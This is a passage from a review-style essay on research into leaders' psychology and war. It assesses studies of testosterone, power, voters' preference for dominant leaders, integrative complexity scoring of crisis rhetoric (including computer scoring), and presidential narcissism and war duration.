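When Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the later meta-analysis with only the studies that measured testosterone directly or gave it to people, the result barely changed. This suggests that the finger measurements behind 51 of the 94 results did not pull the average far towards zero, as they would if they were a poor guide to testosterone.

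A more likely reason is that the two teams included different kinds of behaviour. Yuan and colleagues included impulsivity and sensation seeking as well as risk-taking, and found that the size of the effect depended on which behaviour a study measured and on whether the researchers gave people testosterone or just measured it. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues searched only for studies of "risk attitude", "risk seeking" or "risk aversion". Someone who loves skydiving may be careful with money, so we could learn little from a link with thrill-seeking about how a leader would weigh an ultimatum.

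The two teams' results are closer for lotteries with stated odds, where Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09, about the same as Yuan's overall estimate. These lotteries were the only type of task with a significant link, but the finding may be a fluke, since task type did not explain the differences between studies overall.

Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may have published positive results more readily, and they call for larger randomised trials. Dreber's trial is one, but it appeared too late for either meta-analysis. Its result for risk falls between theirs, and it deserves more weight than either as evidence of what a short-term rise in testosterone does. Even Yuan's figure would be little help in predicting one man's choice.

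Yuan and colleagues found almost the same effect for estradiol, the main form of oestrogen (g = 0.20), but that estimate was less certain (interval 0.03 to 0.37). Women of reproductive age usually have more estradiol than men. If the estimate is right, there is no simple hormonal reason to expect men to be bolder than women.

### Aggression is not risk-taking

The men in Dreber's trial chose between lotteries and faced no opponent, so the trial measured their tolerance for uncertainty. Aggression means harming someone, which may involve little or no risk. A powerful state that bombs a weak one, for example, may be in very little danger. So testosterone could still affect how leaders respond to an insult or attack, even if it doesn't change their taste for risk.

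*Exogenous Testosterone Rapidly Increases Aggressive Behavior in Dominant and Impulsive Men* (2017) reports a trial in which 121 men took testosterone or a placebo and then played a game for points. An opponent appeared to steal some of their points, and they could retaliate by taking points from him without gaining any themselves. Overall, testosterone did not change how often they retaliated. It increased retaliation only among men who scored relatively high on dominance or low on self-control.

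This is the most interesting result for studying leaders, because people with a strong drive to get their way are probably more common in politics than elsewhere. But it rests on subgroups of a fairly small trial. Dreber and colleagues point out that small hormone studies report many such interactions, usually without a published analysis plan. In their own trial, men who scored high on dominance were no more likely than others to become competitive after taking testosterone. That trial measured competing for money rather than punishing a thief, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it makes that result less convincing.

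*Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression* reports a meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues, which found that people's normal testosterone level was very weakly related to aggression. Short-term changes in testosterone had a somewhat stronger link, and both links were significant only in men. Provocation can change testosterone levels, and that change can then affect how a person responds.

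Some psychologists think these links are weak because testosterone's effect depends on cortisol. In 2010 Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs proposed the dual-hormone hypothesis, which holds that testosterone makes people more dominant when their cortisol is low, but has no effect or the opposite effect when it is high. If they are right, testosterone should affect leaders less in a crisis than at other times, because stress raises cortisol, though it could still make those who stay calm more dominant.

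Support for the hypothesis is weak. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies found a small interaction between the hormones, but its size and direction varied considerably across studies. The interaction was stronger for measures of status than for aggression. The hair study found an interaction for risk-taking among men, but its sample was small. Dreber and colleagues found no interaction in the predicted direction among their 1,000 men, and Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues found only seven relevant studies on risk, too few to pool.

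### Feeling powerful

Research on power is easier to connect with leaders than research on hormones, because every leader has power. In 2006 the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported five studies in which people who felt powerful judged risks more optimistically and chose riskier options. In one study, negotiators who felt more powerful were more willing to reveal their interests, which might lead to a better deal but could also let the other side exploit them. Anderson and Galinsky attributed the extra risk-taking to optimism. If so, power acts like anger in Lerner and Keltner's account, making the odds look better than they are.

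Much of the later research supports them. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 1,712 results from 269,534 people and found that power is associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feelings and less inhibited behaviour. Powerlessness is associated with caution, though less strongly. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, compares power to caffeine in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) because he thinks it strengthens a person's existing tendencies, making some people more helpful and others more aggressive.

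But many of the experiments behind this research don't give anyone power, which is a serious weakness. Typically, researchers ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others to write about an ordinary day. Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find and may play along. Up to 2015, more than half of the methods used to create a sense of power in experiments were of this kind, according to *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021).

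Khademi and colleagues compared two ways of studying power in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Some participants wrote about a memory of power. Others were given a little real power by deciding how to share out lottery tickets among five other participants, while their control group watched but had no say. The researchers later asked participants to pick the study's hypothesis from a list and state its direction. Of those who had done the writing task, 39% got it right, compared with 20% in the ticket version.

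Participants with power then rated themselves as slightly more willing to take risks than other participants did (0.17 points on a seven-point scale, a d of about 0.1). But they took no more risks in the balloon-pumping game or in a paid lottery, and both results rule out an effect larger than a d of about 0.12. So people who feel powerful may think of themselves as bolder without taking more risks, at least when a risk could lose them something.

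Another well-known claim about power has replicated less well. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, among 42 people, those who held expansive poses for a couple of minutes differed afterwards in testosterone, cortisol and risk-taking from those who held cramped ones. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people and an experimenter who did not know which pose each person had held. Expansive poses made participants report feeling more powerful but did not change their hormones or risk-taking. According to FORRT's *Power Posing*, a record of replication attempts, other researchers have also failed to replicate the 2010 results, and one team found that expansive poses made people feel less powerful.

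Researchers cannot randomly assign people to run a country, and having participants share out lottery tickets is a very weak substitute. A president who has spent four years surrounded by people who agree with him might well become overconfident in a way that no online experiment could reproduce.

Holding power also gives a leader something to lose. Ronay and von Hippel (2010), in *Power, testosterone, and risk‐taking*, describe earlier work by Jon Maner and colleagues which found that power made people more cautious if they strongly desired it. Most heads of government have spent years trying to get the job, so they may resemble these people more than they resemble the average student. Loss aversion may have the same effect, making a leader who is satisfied with being in office as reluctant to risk losing it as to risk losing territory.

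### What threatened voters want

Dominance could affect crises even if dominant people respond to pressure as everyone else does, because voters may be more likely to choose them when a crisis is coming. In 2017 Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan published three studies of when people prefer dominant leaders to prestigious ones, who gain their rank through respect and expertise. The studies covered more than 140,000 people in 69 countries over two decades. Support for dominant leaders rose with economic uncertainty, measured by poverty, unemployment and empty housing. The researchers argued that this uncertainty makes people feel they have lost control of their lives, and that a dominant leader seems to restore some of that control.

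Kakkar and Sivanathan studied economic threats. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues studied war in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (2025), which surveyed 5,008 people in 25 countries. They randomly assigned people to imagine that their country was at war, that it was at peace, or simply that they were about to elect a new leader. Participants then chose who should lead the country from each of ten pairs of faces. Each pair showed two versions of the same face, one altered to look more dominant and the other less dominant. The researchers chose faces that resembled people in each country.

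People who imagined a war were more likely to prefer a leader with a dominant face. The preference for dominant leaders was also stronger among participants who saw society as dangerous and among people in countries with more reason to be alert to conflict. Laustsen and colleagues argue that humans evolved to follow forceful people when their group is in danger, because such people can hurt enemies and punish group members who shirk.

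Their results support the claim that threat increases the appeal of dominance, but don't establish the evolutionary explanation. People could just as easily learn what a wartime leader looks like from films and history lessons. Most of the samples were students or other easily recruited volunteers, who were more educated than the general population. Voters also know far more about real candidates than what their faces look like.

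Dominance can also become more appealing without being the trait people prefer overall. Laustsen and colleagues cite research which found that voters generally want warm and competent leaders, and that followers prefer prestigious people to dominant ones in war as well as peace. In a real case, it can be hard to tell whether people want dominance or prestige. In the last days before the war of June 1967, public pressure helped force the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, to hand the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, a famous former general. Israelis may have wanted someone forceful or someone who had won a war before.

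Elections usually come every few years, so most leaders who face a crisis took office before it began. Threat will therefore bring dominant people to power ahead of a crisis only if voters feel the danger long enough in advance. They are quite likely to do so when hostility between two states builds up over years, as it often does between old rivals. Both sides may then choose more forceful leaders at the same time, each partly in response to the other.

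To find out how much a leader's character adds to the risk of war, historians have to compare leaders who took office when their countries were in similar danger. If dominant leaders fight twice as many wars as mild ones, but voters mostly elect them when war is already twice as likely, the existing danger explains the whole difference.

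## What leaders' words show about their thinking in crises

Voters may choose a forceful leader because danger is already rising, so researchers need evidence of how leaders think to separate the effects of their minds from those of their circumstances. Most of that evidence comes from leaders' speeches, letters, diplomatic notes and sometimes recordings of meetings. Since 1976 psychologists have scored such texts for integrative complexity, a measure on which one-sided arguments score lowest. If pressure narrows leaders' thinking as it seems to narrow volunteers' thinking, leaders' scores should fall as a crisis gets worse.

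### How the scoring works

Scorers rate each paragraph from 1 to 7 based on differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising that an issue has more than one side, or that more than one view of it is legitimate. Integration means connecting those sides, for example by weighing a trade-off or combining them in a new policy. A paragraph with neither scores 1, one with differentiation alone scores 3, and one with both scores 5. A score of 7 also requires an overarching principle that explains how the parts affect each other. Scorers give a 2, 4 or 6 when a paragraph only hints at the next level.

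Suppose a leader in the dispute over 100 square kilometres of land rejects the settlement in this invented speech:

> This land is ours and always has been. Everyone agrees that our neighbour's claim is worthless. We will accept nothing less than all of it, and if they refuse to leave, we will make them.

This would score 1, because the leader allows for only one view. Here is the same position, rewritten to score about 5:

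> Our neighbour's claim has some basis, since its people have farmed this land for generations, and a compromise would spare both countries a war this year. But a compromise made under threat would invite more threats, so we have to weigh peace now against peace later. We will insist on all of the land, and we will guarantee their farmers the right to stay.

The second speaker accepts that the other side has a case, weighs one goal against another and settles on a policy that draws on both. Yet both speakers make the same demand and run the same risk of war, which the score doesn't reflect because it measures how someone argues, not what they conclude.

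Small phrases can decide a complexity score. In a training exercise from the University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, the word "rather" is too weak a qualification to lift a sentence above a score of 1, but "among other things" counts as a sign that the writer sees alternatives. Scorers therefore need training, and they qualify when their scores correlate at 0.85 or higher with an expert's, according to *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992). A researcher picks paragraphs at random and, as far as possible, removes whatever would identify the speaker and date before passing them to the scorers. Even so, a scorer who reads about missiles in Cuba will recognize the crisis and know how it ended.

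Researchers usually average the scores of at least five paragraphs for each leader and period, and many studies report averages between 1 and 2. With so few paragraphs, a single score can noticeably change the average. If five paragraphs score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average is 2.0. If the leader had phrased one of the 3s more bluntly, so that it scored 1, the average would be 1.6. A drop of that size could look like the leader's thinking had become simpler under pressure.

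### The disruptive-stress hypothesis

Peter Suedfeld, the Canadian psychologist who led much of this work, argues that complex thinking takes time, energy and attention, so people ration it. When they face a problem with no simple answer, they search for information and their thinking becomes more complex. If the problem becomes too severe or lasts too long, they exhaust themselves and their thinking becomes simpler. They then look for a simple way out, which in an international crisis may be an attack. Suedfeld calls this drop in complexity "disruptive stress" and sets out the theory in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (2010).

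The letters of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, became less complex as his army lost men and supplies. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that his integrative complexity score fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, then recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. The paper also cites an experiment in which noise lowered students' scores and a field study in which scores fell as an exam approached. Both results agree with the finding by Shields and colleagues that acute stress slightly impairs mental flexibility.

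The theory is hard to test because complexity can rise or fall under stress, and nobody knows in advance where a particular leader's turning point lies. Researchers can explain a rise in a president's score as manageable strain and a fall as too much strain. Janis and Mann's model has the same weakness. Researchers therefore need a prediction that could fail, and the one they have used most is that complexity should fall before wars but not in crises that end peacefully.

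### 1914 and 1962

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of July 1914 and Korea in 1950 ended in war. The Agadir crisis of 1911 (when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

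The comparison between 1911 and 1914 is the most useful because several of the same governments took part in both crises, so differences in language or diplomatic style can't easily explain the result. But five crises is a very small sample, and scoring more messages from each adds little because they share writers and circumstances. Even if both war crises had scored below all three peaceful ones, that would happen by luck one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two crises out of five. Suedfeld and Tetlock also knew how each crisis had ended when they chose it. In Korea, the shooting started before American leaders knew they had a crisis, so any blunt language they used may have been a response to a war others had begun.

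Stress alone poorly explains why the crises of 1914 and 1962 ended differently. The most intense phase of each lasted twelve days. In 1914 it ran from Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August, and in 1962 from the day Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba to Khrushchev's announcement that he would withdraw them. If anything, nuclear weapons made the danger greater in 1962. One difference is that Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued, whereas the general staffs of 1914 believed that whoever mobilised late would lose. Janis and Mann linked that kind of belief to panic.

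The governments of 1914 may also have been working from distorted information. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, compared how British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents reported statements from each side. The reports exaggerated the language of power in the other side's statements and understated it in their own side's, and the gap grew as war approached. Winter contrasts this with the American and Soviet press in 1962. A minister who reads only the most menacing version of an adversary's statements may well reply in simple terms even if he isn't exhausted.

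### Kennedy's advisers

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a rare case in which researchers can study what leaders said in private, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored the complexity of what officials said and wrote before, during and after the crisis. Scores stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. They rose as the group took in the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as no solution appeared and options closed off.

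That pattern fits the stress hypothesis but seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which messages became more complex as the climax approached. The results may differ because the earlier study covers messages between governments, while this one covers what American officials said among themselves and to the public. The complexity of the officials' statements fell and the crisis still ended in peace, so a drop doesn't have to lead to war.

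President Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, were exceptions to the fall in scores. In their 2003 review, Suedfeld and colleagues point out that the brothers knew of a secret assurance that American missiles would later leave Turkey, so they still had a way out when others thought the options were running out. They say only the brothers knew, but Dean Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and several other advisers were in the room on the evening of 27 October when Kennedy settled on the assurance. The explanation therefore needs checking against those advisers' scores from that evening on.

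Guttieri and colleagues found no significant difference in complexity between the hawks in the Cuban missile crisis, who wanted early military action, and the doves, who preferred patience and diplomacy. They suggest that the two groups may have been less divided than people later thought, or that the scoring may miss this kind of conflict over values. Advisers may also have complicated reasons for supporting an air strike, which would make the result less surprising. But *Political Rhetoric of Leaders under Stress in the Gulf Crisis* (Wallace, Suedfeld and Thachuk, 1993) found that doves scored higher than hawks in 1990 and 1991, so the two crises don't support a general rule.

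### Before an attack

If leaders speak more simply after deciding to attack, the change could warn the intended victim. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, looked for such changes in documents from nine twentieth-century crises. The attackers' integrative complexity fell between three months and two to four weeks before the attack. The victims' complexity rose in the last weeks, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack and just after it.

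Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found that UN speeches about the Middle East became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. The pattern held for Israel, the Arab states and the United States, but not for the Soviet Union. Israel's speeches changed the most. Wallace and colleagues found a similar drop in complexity before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and later scores moved with each side's fortunes in the war.

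The surprise attacks are the best evidence that leaders don't always simplify their language for effect. An attacker who wants to keep a secret should try to sound reasonable, but these attackers sounded less reasonable. Their language may have become simpler because they had made a decision, with no stress involved. The scores of the victims' leaders suggest this, because they also faced growing danger in those last weeks, yet their language became more complex, perhaps because they still had a decision to make.

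All the attacks in these studies actually happened, and the researchers knew the dates before they began. To learn how well a drop in complexity predicts an attack, they would also have to count the drops that no attack followed. The Middle East study contains a likely example. Israeli and Arab speeches were also simple in 1976, and Suedfeld and colleagues thought this might be a sign of a coming major war, although they allowed that it might only reflect the civil war in Lebanon. But in November 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem to seek peace.

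### Words meant for an audience

A simple speech may show only what a leader wants others to believe. A president who fears that the adversary doubts his resolve has good reason to leave out his own doubts, and one who wants to look reasonable might express doubts he doesn't have. Philip Tetlock, who worked with Suedfeld on the early studies, has argued that leaders use both tactics. A drop in complexity may be a useful warning whether it reflects strain or strategy, but it supports the stress hypothesis only if it reflects strain.

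Researchers have tried to tell whether leaders' thinking becomes simpler or only their public language does by comparing their public and private statements. If leaders simplify only for show, their private papers should stay complex as war approaches. The review by Suedfeld and colleagues counts two studies that found this gap and three that did not. One of the two, by Guttieri and colleagues, found that the public statements of the president's advisers made their thinking seem less careful than it was. But eminent people often expect historians to read their letters and diaries, so even private papers may be written with an audience in mind.

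The policy a speaker is defending also affects the complexity score. In 1987 Zeev Maoz and Anat Shayer reported that Israeli prime ministers used more complex arguments when they asked parliament to support conciliation than when they asked it to support a hard line. Compromise is harder to explain, because the speaker has to say what the other side will get and why it deserves it. Leaders in peaceful crises might therefore produce more complex texts because they are defending a deal. The complexity would then result from the choice of peace rather than cause it.

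Ghostwriters are less of a problem than one might expect. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that leaders edit important speeches heavily or hire writers who think as they do. In a study of Canadian prime ministers, Elizabeth Ballard found that prepared and spontaneous speeches scored about the same on average. Japanese prime ministers are one exception, because by custom they deliver speeches that officials have written. Professional translation doesn't seem to change scores either, at least between European languages.

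A more serious problem is that the form of a text affects its score. Written texts tend to score higher than spoken ones, and people with time to plan score higher than those without. A crisis may push a leader from prepared addresses to hurried press conferences, and the average score could fall for that reason alone. Studies of American and Canadian politicians have found that campaigning also lowers scores. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing texts of the same type, but a crisis often produces too few of them.

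### Scoring by computer

Hand scoring is too slow for large collections of texts. A trained scorer gets through two or three paragraphs a minute, so a million paragraphs would take at least 5,500 hours. Computer programs can do the work quickly, but only some of them measure the same thing as hand scoring.

Suedfeld compared hand scoring with a program from Margaret Hermann's group that counts words such as "possibly" and "certainly" and is meant to describe a leader's lasting personality. The methods' scores correlated at only 0.13 and 0.12 in two sets of texts. He then compared the methods on 1,255 paragraphs by Mikheil Saakashvili, Georgia's president, from the months around the 2008 war with Russia. The hand scores fell when tension rose in the spring, recovered during negotiations and dropped steeply once fighting began, while the program's scores did not follow the tension.

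Suedfeld takes this as support for using hand scoring to forecast violence, but the timing weakens the claim. The steep drop came in the period that began on 7 August, the day the war started, and the average for the eleven weeks before it was relatively high. An EU-commissioned inquiry later concluded that open hostilities began with a Georgian attack on the town of Tskhinvali on the night of 7 August. If so, Saakashvili was an attacker whose speeches showed no clear drop beforehand, unless a brief fall in the last few weeks was averaged out.

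A newer program, AutoIC, does better because its designers built it to imitate hand scoring. It holds more than 3,500 words and phrases, each worth points according to how reliably it signals complexity. "On the other hand", for example, adds 2 points to a starting score of 1. A paragraph can't score above 3 unless it also contains phrases that signal integration. In the developers' tests, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of trained scorers at about 0.46 for single paragraphs and 0.82 for whole documents, so it scores single paragraphs poorly but long texts fairly well.

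Automated scoring can also produce a smaller effect than human scoring. Human scorers had found that American presidents' State of the Union speeches became simpler over their first term (d = 0.33). When the developers of the AutoIC program used it on the same speeches, d was only 0.06. They scored every paragraph, while the human scorers had sampled a few, so the first result may have been exaggerated. The program may also have missed something.

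### Two centuries of heads of government

To avoid choosing crises by their outcome, Bradford Morrison, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, used AutoIC to score American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth to the twenty-first century. He then compared the scores with records of their states' confrontations and crises. In his 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, he tested whether complex thinkers avoid violence because they are better at finding solutions that both sides can accept, or whether simple thinkers avoid it because adversaries believe their threats and back down.

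The results favour the first idea. When leaders' texts were less complex, their states relied more on violence, showed more hostility and suffered more deaths. But complexity had no statistically significant link to starting the violence or to success in the crisis. This is a much better test than the early studies, and it only partly supports them. Their most dramatic claim was that leaders' language becomes simpler when they are about to attack. Morrison's significant results concern how violent a confrontation became, which is different because a state can suffer heavy losses when someone else attacks it.

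Morrison presented an earlier stage of the project in 2023 in NSI's *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, slides from a talk hosted by an American research company. The collection then held 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 leaders. Of the 175 crises since 1918 that involved one of the three states, 142 had enough text to score. The average scores ran from 1.29 to 2.58, with a median of 1.93.

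Leaders' texts tended to be simpler in the two months before a crisis (p = 0.010). If a state normally has a 10% chance of entering a crisis in a given two-month period, a fall of 0.3 points in its leader's complexity score would go with a chance of about 13%, assuming that Morrison used the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. The difference is real across a century of data, but it is too small to be a strong basis for warning of a crisis.

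Leaders with lower scores during a crisis also responded more forcefully, on a scale from words alone to violence (p = 0.04). But the link was no longer significant once Morrison accounted for how grave the threat was and whether the crisis had begun with violence. An attack could easily produce both the blunt language and the forceful response. After Pearl Harbor, almost any American president would have spoken plainly and gone to war, whatever his habits of thought.

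Morrison's finding about the gravest crises is the hardest for the stress hypothesis to explain. When a state faced a threat to its existence or the prospect of grave damage, its leader's texts were *more* complex than in other crises, by 0.11 points (p = 0.01). The difference is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring crises, but the hypothesis predicts the opposite, since such threats should be the most stressful. Suedfeld could reply that people devote more effort to important problems, and that these leaders had not yet exhausted themselves. That may be right, but then even a threat to national survival doesn't usually push leaders past the point where stress starts to reduce complexity.

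The extreme cases raise the same doubt. The lowest score was for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of August 1964, when President Johnson ordered air strikes after reports that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers. The United States was in no danger, but Johnson was running for election and asking Congress for authority to use force, so he had good reason to keep his message simple. In the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, the Soviet Union was among the highest scorers and the United States among the lowest, although Khrushchev had issued the ultimatum.

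The highest complexity score was Britain's in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of two treaties and the British government decided not to resist. British texts from the 1938 Munich crisis also scored near the top. Suedfeld and colleagues warn against treating complexity as wisdom, and give the example of Neville Chamberlain, whose policy balanced deterrence against reassurance. Winston Churchill argued for years, in much simpler terms, that Hitler understood only force.

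## Leaders' personality and life history, and the use of force

The complexity of a leader's speeches can change within weeks, so it reflects the situation at least as much as the person. People who ask whether a war would have happened under a different president are usually thinking of more lasting differences, such as vanity, a love of excitement or years in the army. Leaders rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so researchers ask experts to answer for them or study the leaders' biographical records.

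### Scoring a dead president's personality

In a study published in 2000, Steven Rubenzer, Thomas Faschingbauer and Deniz Ones asked more than 100 historians and other experts, each of whom had written at least one book about a US president, to fill in a standard personality questionnaire about him. The experts had to describe the president as he was five years before he took office. The questionnaire has more than 200 questions and measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has six narrower parts, called facets. Extraversion, for example, includes assertiveness and excitement-seeking.

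One historian may admire a president whom another dislikes, so researchers check how closely the experts agree and average their ratings, which partly cancels out individual biases. If two historians' ratings of a trait typically correlate at 0.5, the averages of two groups of three historians would correlate at about 0.75. But 100 experts spread over some forty presidents provide only two or three for each. Checking agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share, perhaps because they relied on the same memoirs.

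*Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, a 2021 working paper by John Harden, then a doctoral student at Ohio State University, uses these answers to estimate presidents' grandiose narcissism. This is the trait that was associated with unprovoked attacks among men in the diamond war game. Among 828 Germans who had taken both the personality questionnaire and a narcissism questionnaire, the more narcissistic tended to score higher on assertiveness and excitement-seeking and lower on modesty, compliance and straightforwardness. Harden added up each president's scores on these five facets, giving the most weight to modesty because it had the strongest link with narcissism (−0.62).

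Among the 19 presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush, Lyndon Johnson scored highest on narcissism, followed by Theodore Roosevelt and Richard Nixon. McKinley, William Howard Taft and Calvin Coolidge scored lowest. Harden points out that this order matches the presidents' reputations. The match is reassuring, but it is not an independent check, because the experts helped to make those reputations.

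### Quarrels with great powers

In an earlier study, published in 2021, Harden counted the years in which the United States started a militarized dispute with another great power, such as the Soviet Union or China, without seeking support from allies. He controlled for war-weariness, recession, the Cold War, the president's party and military experience, whether the president was in his final term, and whether one party controlled the government.

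*U.S. Presidents' narcissism linked to international conflict* (2021), a university press release, gives the chance of at least one such dispute in a given year as about 4% overall, about 29% for the most narcissistic presidents and below 1% for the least narcissistic. If each year is independent, the chance over a four-year term would be about 15% for a typical president and 75% for one of the most narcissistic.

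Harden thinks narcissistic presidents pick great powers as opponents because smaller ones bring less glory, and act alone because they don't want to share the credit. The raw figures fit this. Unilateral disputes with great powers made up between 33% and 71% of the disputes started by each of the three most narcissistic presidents, and the three least narcissistic started no such disputes.

If the effect is real, it is far larger than the pooled effects of stress or testosterone. But with a yearly chance of 4%, there were probably few such disputes to study, and some were connected. In October 1969, for example, Nixon sent nuclear-armed bombers on patrols near the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would put pressure on North Vietnam. Johnson and Nixon were fighting a war next to China against an enemy with Chinese and Soviet support, so they had more occasions for disputes with those countries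 than Coolidge did. Controlling for the Cold War only partly accounts for this, because it treats the Vietnam years like the quieter years around them.

### Presidents at war

Harden also argues, in *Looking Like a Winner* (2023), that narcissistic leaders prolong wars because they refuse to end them looking like losers. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which defines a war between states as sustained combat with at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. By that definition, the United States fought 11 wars between 1897 and 2008. Grabmeier (2022), in *US presidential narcissism linked to longer wars*, reports that the eight presidents with above-average narcissism spent an average of 613 days at war, compared with 136 for the other eleven.

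The table shows the ten presidents who were at war, with figures from Harden's working paper. Scores are in standard deviations above or below the average of all 19 presidents.

| President | Narcissism score | Days at war |
|---|---|---|
| Lyndon Johnson | +2.17 | 1,443 |
| Richard Nixon | +1.41 | 1,468 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | +0.90 | 1,222 |
| Bill Clinton | +0.65 | 78 |
| Woodrow Wilson | +0.53 | 573 |
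| George W. Bush | +0.31 | 120 |
| Harry Truman | −0.54 | 1,063 |
| Dwight Eisenhower | −0.78 | 188 |
| George H. W. Bush | −0.86 | 85 |
| William McKinley | −1.09 | 170 |

The correlation between narcissism and days at war is about 0.60 across all 19 presidents, but it falls to about 0.25 without Johnson and Nixon. A correlation that small could easily arise by chance among 17 people. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the Vietnam War, which Nixon inherited from Johnson. Theodore Roosevelt, the second most narcissistic president, spent no days at war in office. Harden replies that Roosevelt volunteered to fight in Cuba in 1898 and, as president, nearly went to war with Germany over Venezuela. Both are true, but Harden probably would not have searched for similar evidence in the biography of a less narcissistic president such as Coolidge.

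The definition of war also affects the totals. George W. Bush has only 120 days at war because the dataset counts the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as wars between states, but leaves out the years of fighting insurgents that followed. Counting those years would give him more days at war than anyone else in the table, although his narcissism was only slightly above average.

Harden also modelled the chance that a war would end in any given month. He controlled for difficult terrain, both sides' military strategies, the number of countries fighting, the balance of power and whether the president came from the South, where some researchers think a culture of honour makes leaders more reluctant to back down. More narcissistic presidents had longer wars in every version of his main model, which assumes that the chance of peace changes over time along a particular curve.

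The result was weaker in the Cox model, a common alternative that doesn't assume a particular curve for how the chance of a war ending changes over time. With narcissism as the only explanatory variable, a president one standard deviation more narcissistic than another had about 45% of the other's chance of seeing the war end in a given month. The 95% interval ran from 20% to 99%, so it only just excludes no effect. With the full set of controls, the link was no longer statistically significant. Harden argues that 11 wars are too few for a Cox model. But they are also too few for any model with five or six explanatory variables, since statisticians often recommend at least ten events for each one.

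In a further analysis, Harden compared 130 president-years. After he controlled for ten other factors, the odds that the country was at war were about 3.6 times as high for each additional standard deviation of narcissism. The 130 years are not really separate cases, because some of them, such as those from 1965 to 1973, belong to the same war.

### Eisenhower in Korea and Nixon in Vietnam

To see whether vanity had an effect, Harden compared two Republican presidents who each inherited a war in Asia from a Democrat. Eisenhower, who scored low on narcissism, made a secret trip to Korea after his election, talked to the troops and concluded that the United States could not keep taking casualties without results. He turned down General Douglas MacArthur's proposal for an all-out assault with atomic weapons if talks with Stalin failed. He left the bargaining to his negotiators, and the two sides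 signed an armistice in July 1953.

Nixon expected to end the Vietnam War within six months through bombing and pressure from Moscow and Beijing. When that failed, he mostly continued the same approach, though intelligence reports were bleak and his secretaries of state and defence advised caution. In October 1972, the month North Vietnam accepted his terms, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that what mattered was "how does the US look in the way it handles this goddamn thing". After South Vietnam rejected the terms, Nixon made new demands, and he bombed Hanoi heavily in December. In Harden's view, the final settlement was little different from the one Johnson had proposed in 1968.

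This is good evidence that Nixon cared a great deal about looking strong, but weaker evidence that a modest president would have left Vietnam sooner. Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors wanted the Korean War over, whereas North Vietnam's leaders were prepared to keep fighting for years. Eisenhower's restraint also had limits, since his administration agreed on a plan to use atomic weapons against China if the talks failed. Nixon spoke of the country's image, not his own. Harden treats the two as the same in Nixon's mind, but a president who wasn't vain could also worry that allies would stop trusting a country that abandoned one of them.

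### Raters who know the ending

Researchers ask experts to describe a president as he was five years before his inauguration so that his record in office won't affect the score, but this can't work completely. Someone who has written a book about Johnson knows about Vietnam, and may remember him as a more overbearing senator because of it. If so, the war helped produce his narcissism score, and researchers can't use that score to explain the war.

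Historians also know some presidents better than others. Johnson and Nixon both recorded hundreds of hours of private conversation, much of it unflattering. Taft and Coolidge left nothing similar, so they may seem modest partly because there is less evidence about them.

In 1986, Dean Keith Simonton partly solved the problem that raters' knowledge of a president can influence their ratings. He took personality descriptions of 39 presidents from biographies, removed identifying details, and had other people rate the descriptions. But the biographers' own knowledge of the presidents could still have influenced which anecdotes they chose to tell.

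### Other traits

Other studies have used the same expert questionnaires. In 2014 Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen reported that presidents high in excitement-seeking were more likely to use force, and that presidents who were open to trying new things varied more in their decisions. In 2013 Ashley Watts, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues found that historians rated presidents high in grandiose narcissism as more willing to take risks, but they found no significant link between narcissism and foreign policy accomplishments.

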